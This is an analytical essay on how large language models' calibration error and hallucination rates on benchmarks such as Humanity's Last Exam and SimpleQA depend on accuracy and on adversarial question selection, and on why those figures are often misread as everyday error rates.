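GPT-4o had a calibration error of 89 points on Humanity's Last Exam when the benchmark came out in early 2025. By late 2026, the models that got more than 30% of the questions right had errors of 20 to 57 points. Some of that fall would have happened even if models had become no better at judging their own answers, because a model that gets more answers right at the same confidence is less overconfident.

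### How accuracy limits the error

Write $w_k$ for the share of answers in bin $k$, and $d_k$ for the bin's mean confidence minus its accuracy. The overconfidence gap is the weighted average of the $d_k$, and

$$\Bigl|\sum_k w_k d_k\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_k w_k\,|d_k| \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,d_k^2}$$

From left to right, these are the size of the gap, the ECE and the RMS calibration error. The first inequality holds because overconfident and underconfident bins can cancel in the gap but not in the ECE. The second holds because the average of the squared distances, minus the square of their average, is a variance, which can't be negative.

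A model's mean confidence therefore can't exceed its accuracy by more than its RMS error. There is also a lower limit if the model is overconfident in every bin, which is likely when it gets nearly everything wrong. No $d_k$ can be greater than 1, so squaring never makes it larger, and the squared RMS error can't exceed the gap. With $a$ for accuracy, $\bar{c}$ for mean confidence and $E$ for the RMS error, all between 0 and 1,

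$$a + E^2 \;\le\; \bar{c} \;\le\; a + E$$

Applied to three models that Phan and colleagues tested, the last two on text-only questions, this gives:

| Model | Accuracy | RMS error | Lowest possible mean confidence | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 points | 82% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73 points | 62% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 points | 77% | 93% |

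The limits are approximate. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the mean confidence of four models. The paper comes from Scale AI, which made the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. Mean confidence is 96% for o3-mini, three points above the limit, and the figures for the other three models are also slightly above their limits. That can't happen if the confidence and the calibration error come from the same answers, so the published calibration errors are probably a few points too low.

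Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every answer. If its accuracy rises from 5% to 45%, its overconfidence gap, ECE and RMS calibration error all fall from 85 points to 45, even though its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

Han and colleagues showed the same thing with real answers by replacing each model's stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, which contains no information about whether the answer is right. The calibration error was 45 points for o1, which got 8.0% of its answers right, and 36 points for o3, which got 20.3% right.

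### Scores from early 2025 to late 2026

In late 2026, the leaderboard of Phan and colleagues gave both accuracy and calibration error for 53 models. Grouping them by accuracy gives these averages:

| Accuracy | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean calibration error | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 22 | 6.3% | 79.9 points | 86.2 |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | 18.4% | 60.5 points | 78.9 |
| Over 30% | 11 | 41.2% | 44.5 points | 85.7 |

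From the least accurate group to the most accurate, accuracy rises by 35 points and calibration error falls by 35 points. The rise in accuracy could explain the whole fall in error if the models' confidence stayed the same. This doesn't prove that it did, because accuracy plus calibration error gives only an upper limit on mean confidence. Using both the upper and lower limits, mean confidence was between 70% and 86% in the least accurate group and between 62% and 86% in the most accurate, so the leading models may be somewhat less confident than the early ones.

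The picture is similar within companies. The later scores in this table are those that Phan and colleagues listed in May 2026.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model | Rise in accuracy | Fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 2.7%, 89 points | GPT-5.4 Pro: 44.3%, 38 points | 42 points | 51 points |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 4.6%, 88 points | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 46.4%, 51 points | 42 points | 37 points |
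| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 4.1%, 84 points | Claude Opus 4.7: 36.2%, 47 points | 32 points | 37 points |

If confidence stays fixed, each extra point of accuracy reduces the overconfidence gap by one point, so accuracy could account for about four-fifths of OpenAI's improvement, seven-eighths of Anthropic's and all of Google's. But the three earlier models were target models for the benchmark, so they were tested on questions chosen because they had got them wrong. The later models had no part in choosing the questions. Some of the rise in accuracy, and therefore some of the fall in calibration error, comes from this difference.

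Models with similar accuracy can have very different calibration errors. In late 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked third with a calibration error of 51 points, while the model just above it had an accuracy of 46.5% and an error of only 20 points. That model's mean confidence was at most about 67%. If Gemini was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was at least 72%. A more accurate successor can also be worse calibrated. In August 2025, the leader on the list kept by Phan and colleagues had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50 points, compared with 20.3% and 34 points for o3. The University of Sydney (2026) also gives 25.3% as GPT-5's accuracy.

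All of these scores are for models working without tools. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* exists because Scale's list leaves out models that can search the web or run code. Mixing the two kinds of score would make calibration appear to improve when it hadn't. On Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got 56.8% right without tools and 64.7% with them. Since stated confidence can't exceed 100%, its overconfidence gap can be at most about 43 points without tools and 35 points with them.

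A new edition of the benchmark can instead raise calibration error. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a version of HLE-Rolling that replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. A model's calibration error will rise unless its confidence falls on the harder questions.

### Why o3 had a low error

o3's score of 34 points stood out in April 2025, when every earlier model had a much higher error. Han and colleagues investigated whether o3 was really better at judging its answers. They used the benchmark's usual prompt, then repeated the test on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics word problems that all four models almost always solve. In the table, HLE stands for Humanity's Last Exam, and o3-mini's HLE figures are for text-only questions.

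| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE confidence | HLE error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K confidence | GSM8K error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34 points | 96.7% | 84% | 24 points |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57 points | 96.9% | 99% | 3 points |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80 points | 96.2% | 100% | 4 points |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83 points | 96.4% | 100% | 4 points |

o3 was the best calibrated of the four on the hard questions and by far the worst on the easy ones, where it was underconfident. Most of its advantage on Humanity's Last Exam came from stating lower confidence in general. Its confidence figures were spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, and Han and colleagues saw no strong relation between how confident it was and how often it was right. Its error was not significantly better than the 36 points from random confidence. The other three models did significantly worse than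 random.

Beating random numbers is a low bar, too. Stating 20% confidence in every answer would have brought o3's calibration error close to zero.

The prompt also affected measured calibration. Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer. o3 didn't give the explanation, but it stopped giving confidence figures below 50% on GSM8K, and its calibration error there fell from 24 points to 9 with almost no change in accuracy.

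Still, the models were less confident on the harder benchmark. From GSM8K to Humanity's Last Exam, mean confidence fell by 29 points for o3 and 22 for o4-mini, but only 7 for the older o1. These drops were all much smaller than the drops in accuracy, which ranged from 76 to 88 points.

### Calibration error as evidence of confabulation

A model confabulates, or hallucinates, when it makes up a plausible falsehood. On their leaderboard page, Phan and colleagues call calibration errors above 80% together with accuracy below 10% "strong evidence for confabulation/hallucination" in all the models they first measured. The Center for AI Safety has since included miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam in its Risk Index, which averages six tests to rank models by how safe they are, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

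For the early models, the inference is sound as a description of their answers. o1 was right 8% of the time, with a mean confidence of 93%. Even if it was 100% confident in every right answer, its mean confidence in its wrong answers was about 92%. Some of those answers were marked wrong only because the answer key was faulty, but far too few to change the conclusion.

A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model makes few false statements. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the extreme case of a model that always answers wrongly but has no calibration error, because it always states 0% confidence. Conversely, a model that is always right but always states 0% confidence has the largest possible error. o3 partly resembles the first case, since it had the lowest calibration error of its generation but answered four in five questions wrongly.

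In defence of the benchmark, its prompt asks for an answer to every question, so stating 0% confidence is the closest a model can come to saying that it doesn't know. A reader who sees the 0% can ignore the answer, but many people would see only the answer. For them it matters whether the model gives one at all, which calibration error doesn't measure.

A different problem with the Risk Index is that a developer can lower a model's miscalibration score just by making the model more accurate. Greater accuracy is a real benefit, but the model may still be just as confident as before when it is wrong.

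### Separating the level of confidence from its ranking

The overconfidence gap is the simplest addition to the published figures because its sign shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. o3 had an RMS error of 34 points and a gap of +35 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with an RMS error of 24 points and a gap of −13 points on GSM8K. A reader who knew only the RMS errors might lower o3's confidence on both benchmarks, which would worsen its calibration on GSM8K.

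The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence in each answer and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it really assigns to being right. If all answers in a bin have the same confidence, the score splits into three parts:

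$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_k w_k\,d_k^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_k)-a\bigr)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

The first part, calibration, equals the square of the RMS calibration error. The second, discrimination, measures how far accuracy differs between the bins. It lowers the score because a model that separates right answers from wrong ones is more useful. The third part depends only on accuracy.

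Because of that third part, the Brier score isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge either. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103, on their 200 private questions. Gemini was also the most accurate model, answering 82.7% of the questions correctly, but it had a calibration error of 51 points on Humanity's Last Exam.

AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, so it can change little even when calibration error falls sharply. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a page that collects published results, lists an ECE of 0.656 and an AUROC of 0.614 for stated confidence. A correction method called HTC reduced the ECE to 0.031 but raised the AUROC only to 0.644.

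Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that a model's confidence estimates ranked problems usefully but were far too high overall. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model estimated its chance on each one, then spent up to three weeks working on them with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. The researchers excluded eight problems that had already been solved and five that had no clear or faithful statement. The model's mean confidence on the remaining 87 was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). A computer checked the proofs in the formal language Lean.

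| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The ECE was 0.51, but the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems where it gave itself at least a 75% chance of being right, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would therefore do better to choose those 17 than to choose at random, which would yield about two solutions. But with only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.10, so the ranking could be much weaker or stronger than 0.71 suggests.

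The model selected these problems by its own confidence, and no test maker had screened them for ones the model failed. Selecting by confidence favours problems whose chances the model had overestimated, so some overconfidence would be likely on such a list even if the model's estimates were right on average across all open problems.

The Brier score was 0.351. Splitting it by the five confidence bands gives about 0.267 for calibration, minus 0.010 for discrimination, plus 0.093 for the low success rate. These terms add up to 0.350 rather than 0.351 because confidence varies a little within each band. Stating 10.3% for every problem would have scored 0.093, far better than the model did, but would not have helped a mathematician choose where to start. When successes are this rare, ranking the problems well improves the Brier score very little.

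### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to reward models for declining to answer when they are unsure. Humanity's Last Exam gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can never lose by guessing. They propose telling the model a confidence target $t$ and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, with zero for declining. A model with probability $p$ of being right then expects

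$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A target of 50% means a penalty of one point, 75% means three points, and 90% means nine.

With a target of 50%, o3's answers on Humanity's Last Exam would earn about −0.59 points per question, while declining every question would earn zero. If o3 declined only when its confidence was 50% or less, and its accuracy on the remaining questions (roughly half) was still about 20%, it would still lose about 0.3 points per question on the whole test. Penalty scoring thus reveals that o3's confidence was little use for deciding when to answer, a weakness that its calibration error hid.

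Anthropic reports a case where the scoring method affects which model looks better. On factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. It did better when only right answers counted. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Accuracy also affects these scores. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead on AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge and hallucination, Artificial Analysis attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy.

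Penalty scoring doesn't remove the effect of adversarial collection. In the earlier worked example, selection cut the accuracy of a calibrated model's 90%-confidence answers from 90% in the pool to 47% on the test. With a target of 75%, those answers score an average of 0.6 points each on the pool and about −1.1 on the test. Answering was the right choice given the information available to the model, but it lowers its score on the selected questions.

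## What the figures say about typical use

A calibration score applies to typical use only if the test questions resemble the ones people send. Typical use here means all the questions a product's users send over some period, weighted by how often each is sent. A coding assistant and a search engine get different questions, so no single calibration score could apply to typical use of every product.

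SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam differ from ordinary chatbot use in more than difficulty. Both require one short answer per question, and SimpleQA excludes ambiguous questions and questions about this week's news, which real users may well ask. OpenAI tested models on SimpleQA without web access, but ChatGPT can search the web. OpenAI leaves open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also gives accurate long ones.

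Models may also reason less in ordinary use than in tests. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the models ChatGPT switched to in August 2026, the vast majority of use is at the lowest reasoning settings. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest setting.

Error rates also depend heavily on the kind of task. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which models summarise news articles, a common use of chatbots. GPT-4o added or changed facts in 1.5% of its summaries, but it got about 61% of SimpleQA questions wrong.

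### Error rates in real conversations

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's measurements of errors on real ChatGPT traffic. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI compared four models with web browsing switched on. This table gives the results from *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*.

| Model | Wrong claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
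|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These rates are far below the same models' error rates on SimpleQA. o3 got 51% of SimpleQA wrong, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), four times its share of wrong claims in conversations. Adversarial question selection explains only part of the difference, because the conversations also involved browsing, longer answers and other subjects. SimpleQA was also a poor guide to which model was more reliable. o3's error rate on it was ten percentage points lower than GPT-4o's, but the two models had about the same error rate in real use.

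Error rates from realistic conversations also depend on how the test works. AIGazine reports later OpenAI figures from prompts designed to mirror real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of its responses, compared with 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's share of wrong claims was a quarter of what it was in the August 2025 test, but its share of responses with a major error was 50% higher. The prompts, the grading or the version of the model must have changed.

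OpenAI's August 2026 report on GPT-5.6 used three sets of prompts:

- prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
- conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors
- difficult medical, legal and financial questions

An AI grader with web access looked for mistakes. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the others. OpenAI warns that the underlying error rates "do not reflect production prevalence", because it picked prompts likely to cause mistakes.

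OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It measures how often a new response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures. The test resembles adversarial collection because ChatGPT users found the errors in earlier models' responses. OpenAI therefore expects error rates on this set to be much higher than in ordinary use. But users can flag only the errors they notice, so the set probably contains few mistakes plausible enough to go unnoticed.

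OpenAI reports how often these models were wrong but not how confident they were, so its results don't measure calibration. Chhikara's results on FaVIQ come closer to measuring calibration in typical use, because the dataset's questions derive from ones people really asked. GPT-4o was better calibrated on FaVIQ than on SimpleQA, but it was still poorly calibrated. But FaVIQ covers only short factual questions, not requests for advice, summaries or code.

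### Failures on easy questions

Even the strongest models sometimes fail questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, more than half of which include an image. In one, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. Four people tried each original question without tools, and the researchers kept a family only if at least three answered correctly. People typically needed about a minute. The models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

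| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were mostly persistent. If it tried each question four times, it would get at least one try wrong on 2.5% of the questions and all four wrong on 2.1%. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models, these figures are 47.4% and 16.4%. Asking again would therefore expose many of Flash-Lite's errors but few of Astra's. Even when all four tries are wrong, though, the wrong answers may differ, so some of these errors may not be persistent.

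Kelly and colleagues also had an AI judge look for hedging in wrong answers, which is a rough sign of how confident a model sounds. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. A second AI judge put these figures at 26%, 10% and 6%. Most of the wrong answers therefore gave the reader no warning. The researchers didn't measure hedging in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether the models hedged more when they were wrong.

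Humanity's First Exam also selected its questions for errors, so its failure rates don't represent everyday use. Each original question had to produce at least one mistake when five models tried it four times each. If errors are independent, a question every model gets right 99% of the time has an 18% chance of passing this filter, and one they get right 95% of the time has a 64% chance. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not "a uniform sample of everyday queries". They also note that 16 of the 18 models came out after question collection ended.

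### Benchmark results reported as general error rates

Some news reports have presented SimpleQA results without explaining how OpenAI chose the questions. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, Futurism wrote that even the best new models were "far more likely" to give a wrong answer than a right one. That is an overstatement even for SimpleQA, where o1-preview got 42.7% of the questions right and about 48% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The Decoder also covered the release but explained that the percentages describe performance on particularly difficult questions.

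A May 2025 New York Times article, which IEEE ComSoc reproduced, said that SimpleQA "asks more general questions" than PersonQA, a test about public figures. It gave hallucination rates on SimpleQA of 51% for o3 and 79% for o4-mini. "General" fairly described the topics, but a reader could easily take 79% as o4-mini's error rate on general questions. eWeek's *AI's Errors Are Increasing Despite Advances in Reasoning* went further and called the SimpleQA questions "simpler".

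A high error rate on SimpleQA also partly reflects how rarely a model declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues compare o4-mini with the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The two were about equally accurate, at 24% and 22% of all questions. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% of the total wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% of the total wrong.

In 2026, the New York Times applied a SimpleQA error rate to all of Google's searches. At the newspaper's request, the AI startup Oumi entered SimpleQA's questions into Google and checked the AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* gives accuracies of 85% in October and 91% in February, after Google upgraded the underlying model.

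beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the Times's conclusion that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on more than five trillion searches a year. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) puts the number of false or misleading summaries at about 225 billion a year. A 9% error rate across five trillion searches would produce 450 billion, so Chandler's figure would be right only if about half of all searches produced a summary.

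These calculations assume that Google's summaries are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA. A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for and contains wrong answers. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about 3% on SimpleQA and on SimpleQA Verified, Google's corrected version. This is a reasonable response to the complaint about wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the questions are typical, because SimpleQA Verified is a subset of SimpleQA and its questions went through the same selection. The error rate on ordinary searches could be lower than 9%, because many searches are easier than SimpleQA questions, or higher, because others concern breaking news or medical advice.

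### Overconfident on the test, underconfident in use

Suppose that 2% of a user's questions resemble those on a benchmark, where the model is overconfident by 60 points. On the other 98%, it is underconfident by 3 points. Write $s$ for the share of benchmark-like questions, $g_b$ for the overconfidence gap on them and $g_o$ for the gap on all the others. Then

$$\text{overall gap} = s\,g_b + (1-s)\,g_o = 0.02 \times 60 + 0.98 \times (-3) \approx -1.7 \text{ points}$$

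The model is slightly underconfident overall, even though it is severely overconfident on the benchmark. If the gaps between its confidence and accuracy stayed the same on both kinds of question, it would be overconfident overall only when more than about 4.8% of questions resembled the benchmark.

These numbers are invented. A gap of −3 points is plausible for easy questions, since GPT-4o was underconfident by about 5 points on the science trivia that Michael and colleagues used. But GPT-4o's results on FaVIQ suggest that if a user asked mostly obscure factual questions, the model would be overconfident on many of the others as well. The example shows only that a model can have a large gap on a benchmark and a small or negative gap in use.

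Signed gaps average this way because mean confidence and accuracy are both averages. ECE doesn't average this way because it also depends on which answers share a confidence bin. In both rows of this table, the gap is +60 points on the benchmark-like questions and −3 points on the others.

| Benchmark-like questions (2%) | Other questions (98%) | Overall gap | ECE | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
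| 90% confidence, 30% accuracy | 90% confidence, 93% accuracy | −1.7 points | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 70% confidence, 10% accuracy | 90% confidence, 93% accuracy | −1.7 points | 4.1 points | 9.0 points |

In the top row, all the answers have the same confidence and fall into one bin, where the overconfident answers offset some of the underconfidence. The ECE is only 1.7 points, so a low ECE measured on real conversations could hide severe overconfidence on a small group of questions. In the bottom row, the two kinds of question fall into separate bins, so the ECE includes all of the error.

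The example also shows why it is risky to correct a model's confidence using such a benchmark. Lowering the model's confidence by 20 points on every question would shrink its gap on the benchmark from 60 points to 40, but would leave it underconfident by about 22 points in ordinary use.

### Conclusions the figures support

| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model was overconfident on these questions | Yes, if the gap is positive and larger than wrong answer keys could explain | The test measures this directly |
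| One model is better calibrated than another on this test | Yes, if neither was a target model and the difference is larger than chance | Both answered the same questions |
| A newer model judges its own answers better than an older one | Only with more information | Higher accuracy alone can lower calibration error |
| The model should have known that it would get these questions wrong | Only in part | Some errors look the same to the model as its right answers |
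| The model is equally overconfident in ordinary use | No | Ordinary questions differ, and few may resemble the test |
| The model gives false answers to this share of users' questions | No | The test makers favoured questions that models got wrong |
| The model's error rate in ordinary use is no higher than on the test | No | Some ordinary questions may be harder or of a kind the test leaves out |

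Some kinds of question can produce more errors than a test built from difficult questions, so results on such a test aren't necessarily a worst case. Bang and colleagues made up names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by mixing parts of real names, and checked that the results didn't exist. They then asked models about every name, whether or not it had fooled a model. GPT-4o treated the invented thing as real 66% of the time, slightly more often than it gave a wrong answer on SimpleQA. A user who misspells or misremembers the name of a medicine could run into the same problem.

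Longer answers also give a model more chances to be wrong. If a response makes eight claims and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole response has only a 66% chance of being error-free. SimpleQA grades only the fact the question asks for. Oumi found that 91% of the Google summaries it could assess contained the right answer, but that the cited web pages supported only 67% of the claims in them. Unsupported claims may still be true, so this isn't an error rate, but SimpleQA's grading would miss any that are false.

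### Why rare confident mistakes matter

A small average gap can also hide very harmful mistakes. In the top row of the worked example, a user who asks 1,000 questions gets about 14 wrong answers to the 20 benchmark-like ones. The model gives these answers with 90% confidence, the same as for its 911 right answers to other questions. Someone who checks only answers below 80% confidence would catch none of the 14 or so wrong ones.

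An average gap weights every answer equally, but some mistakes do much more harm than others. Slight underconfidence may lead a user to check some right answers unnecessarily, whereas a confident mistake can end up in print. Willison (2026) quotes a New York Times editors' note about an article on Canadian politics. An AI tool had summarised the views of the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, and presented the summary as a quotation. The reporter didn't check it, and the newspaper published words that Poilievre hadn't said.

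Users often get no confidence percentage that might prompt them to check an answer. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), using a chatbot still encourages people to assume that polished answers are correct. For judging the risk in a particular use, such as medical questions, the error rate of the model's confident answers on that kind of question is more helpful than its average gap between confidence and accuracy over all questions.

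### What a benchmark should publish

A benchmark's makers could prevent many of these misreadings by publishing a few more facts with the scores:

- The selection rule, including how many times each model tried a question, whether a refusal counted as a failure, and how many candidate questions they rejected.
- The target models, with their exact versions and settings, so that readers can tell which scores come from models that helped to choose the questions.
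- Each model's mean confidence beside its accuracy, so that readers can work out the overconfidence gap.
- Results on an unfiltered control sample, drawn at random from the question pool before any model's errors affect the choice.

Kelly and colleagues already do some of this for Humanity's First Exam. They name the models they used for selection, state how many attempts each one made, and count the questions they removed at each later stage.

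The control sample is the most valuable addition because it allows a direct comparison of the same model's calibration with and without selection on errors. TruthfulQA's unfiltered questions allow only a rough comparison. A sample of 500 questions would measure a model's accuracy to within about four or five percentage points. The control questions need the same answer-key checks as the rest of the benchmark, preferably by reviewers who don't know which questions are controls. Otherwise, differences in answer-key quality could cause a difference in results between the two sets.

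A control sample still wouldn't show how a model performs in ordinary use, because test writers' questions differ from users' questions even before filtering. To measure ordinary use, developers would have to randomly sample real conversations and record the model's confidence as well as its errors. OpenAI has already measured errors on ChatGPT traffic, so it would mainly need to add confidence measurements.

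Much of the data for a control sample takes little extra work to collect. Test makers who filter questions by model errors already have the target models' answers to every candidate question, including the rejected ones. If they also asked the models for a confidence percentage at that stage, they could report the target models' calibration on the whole pool.
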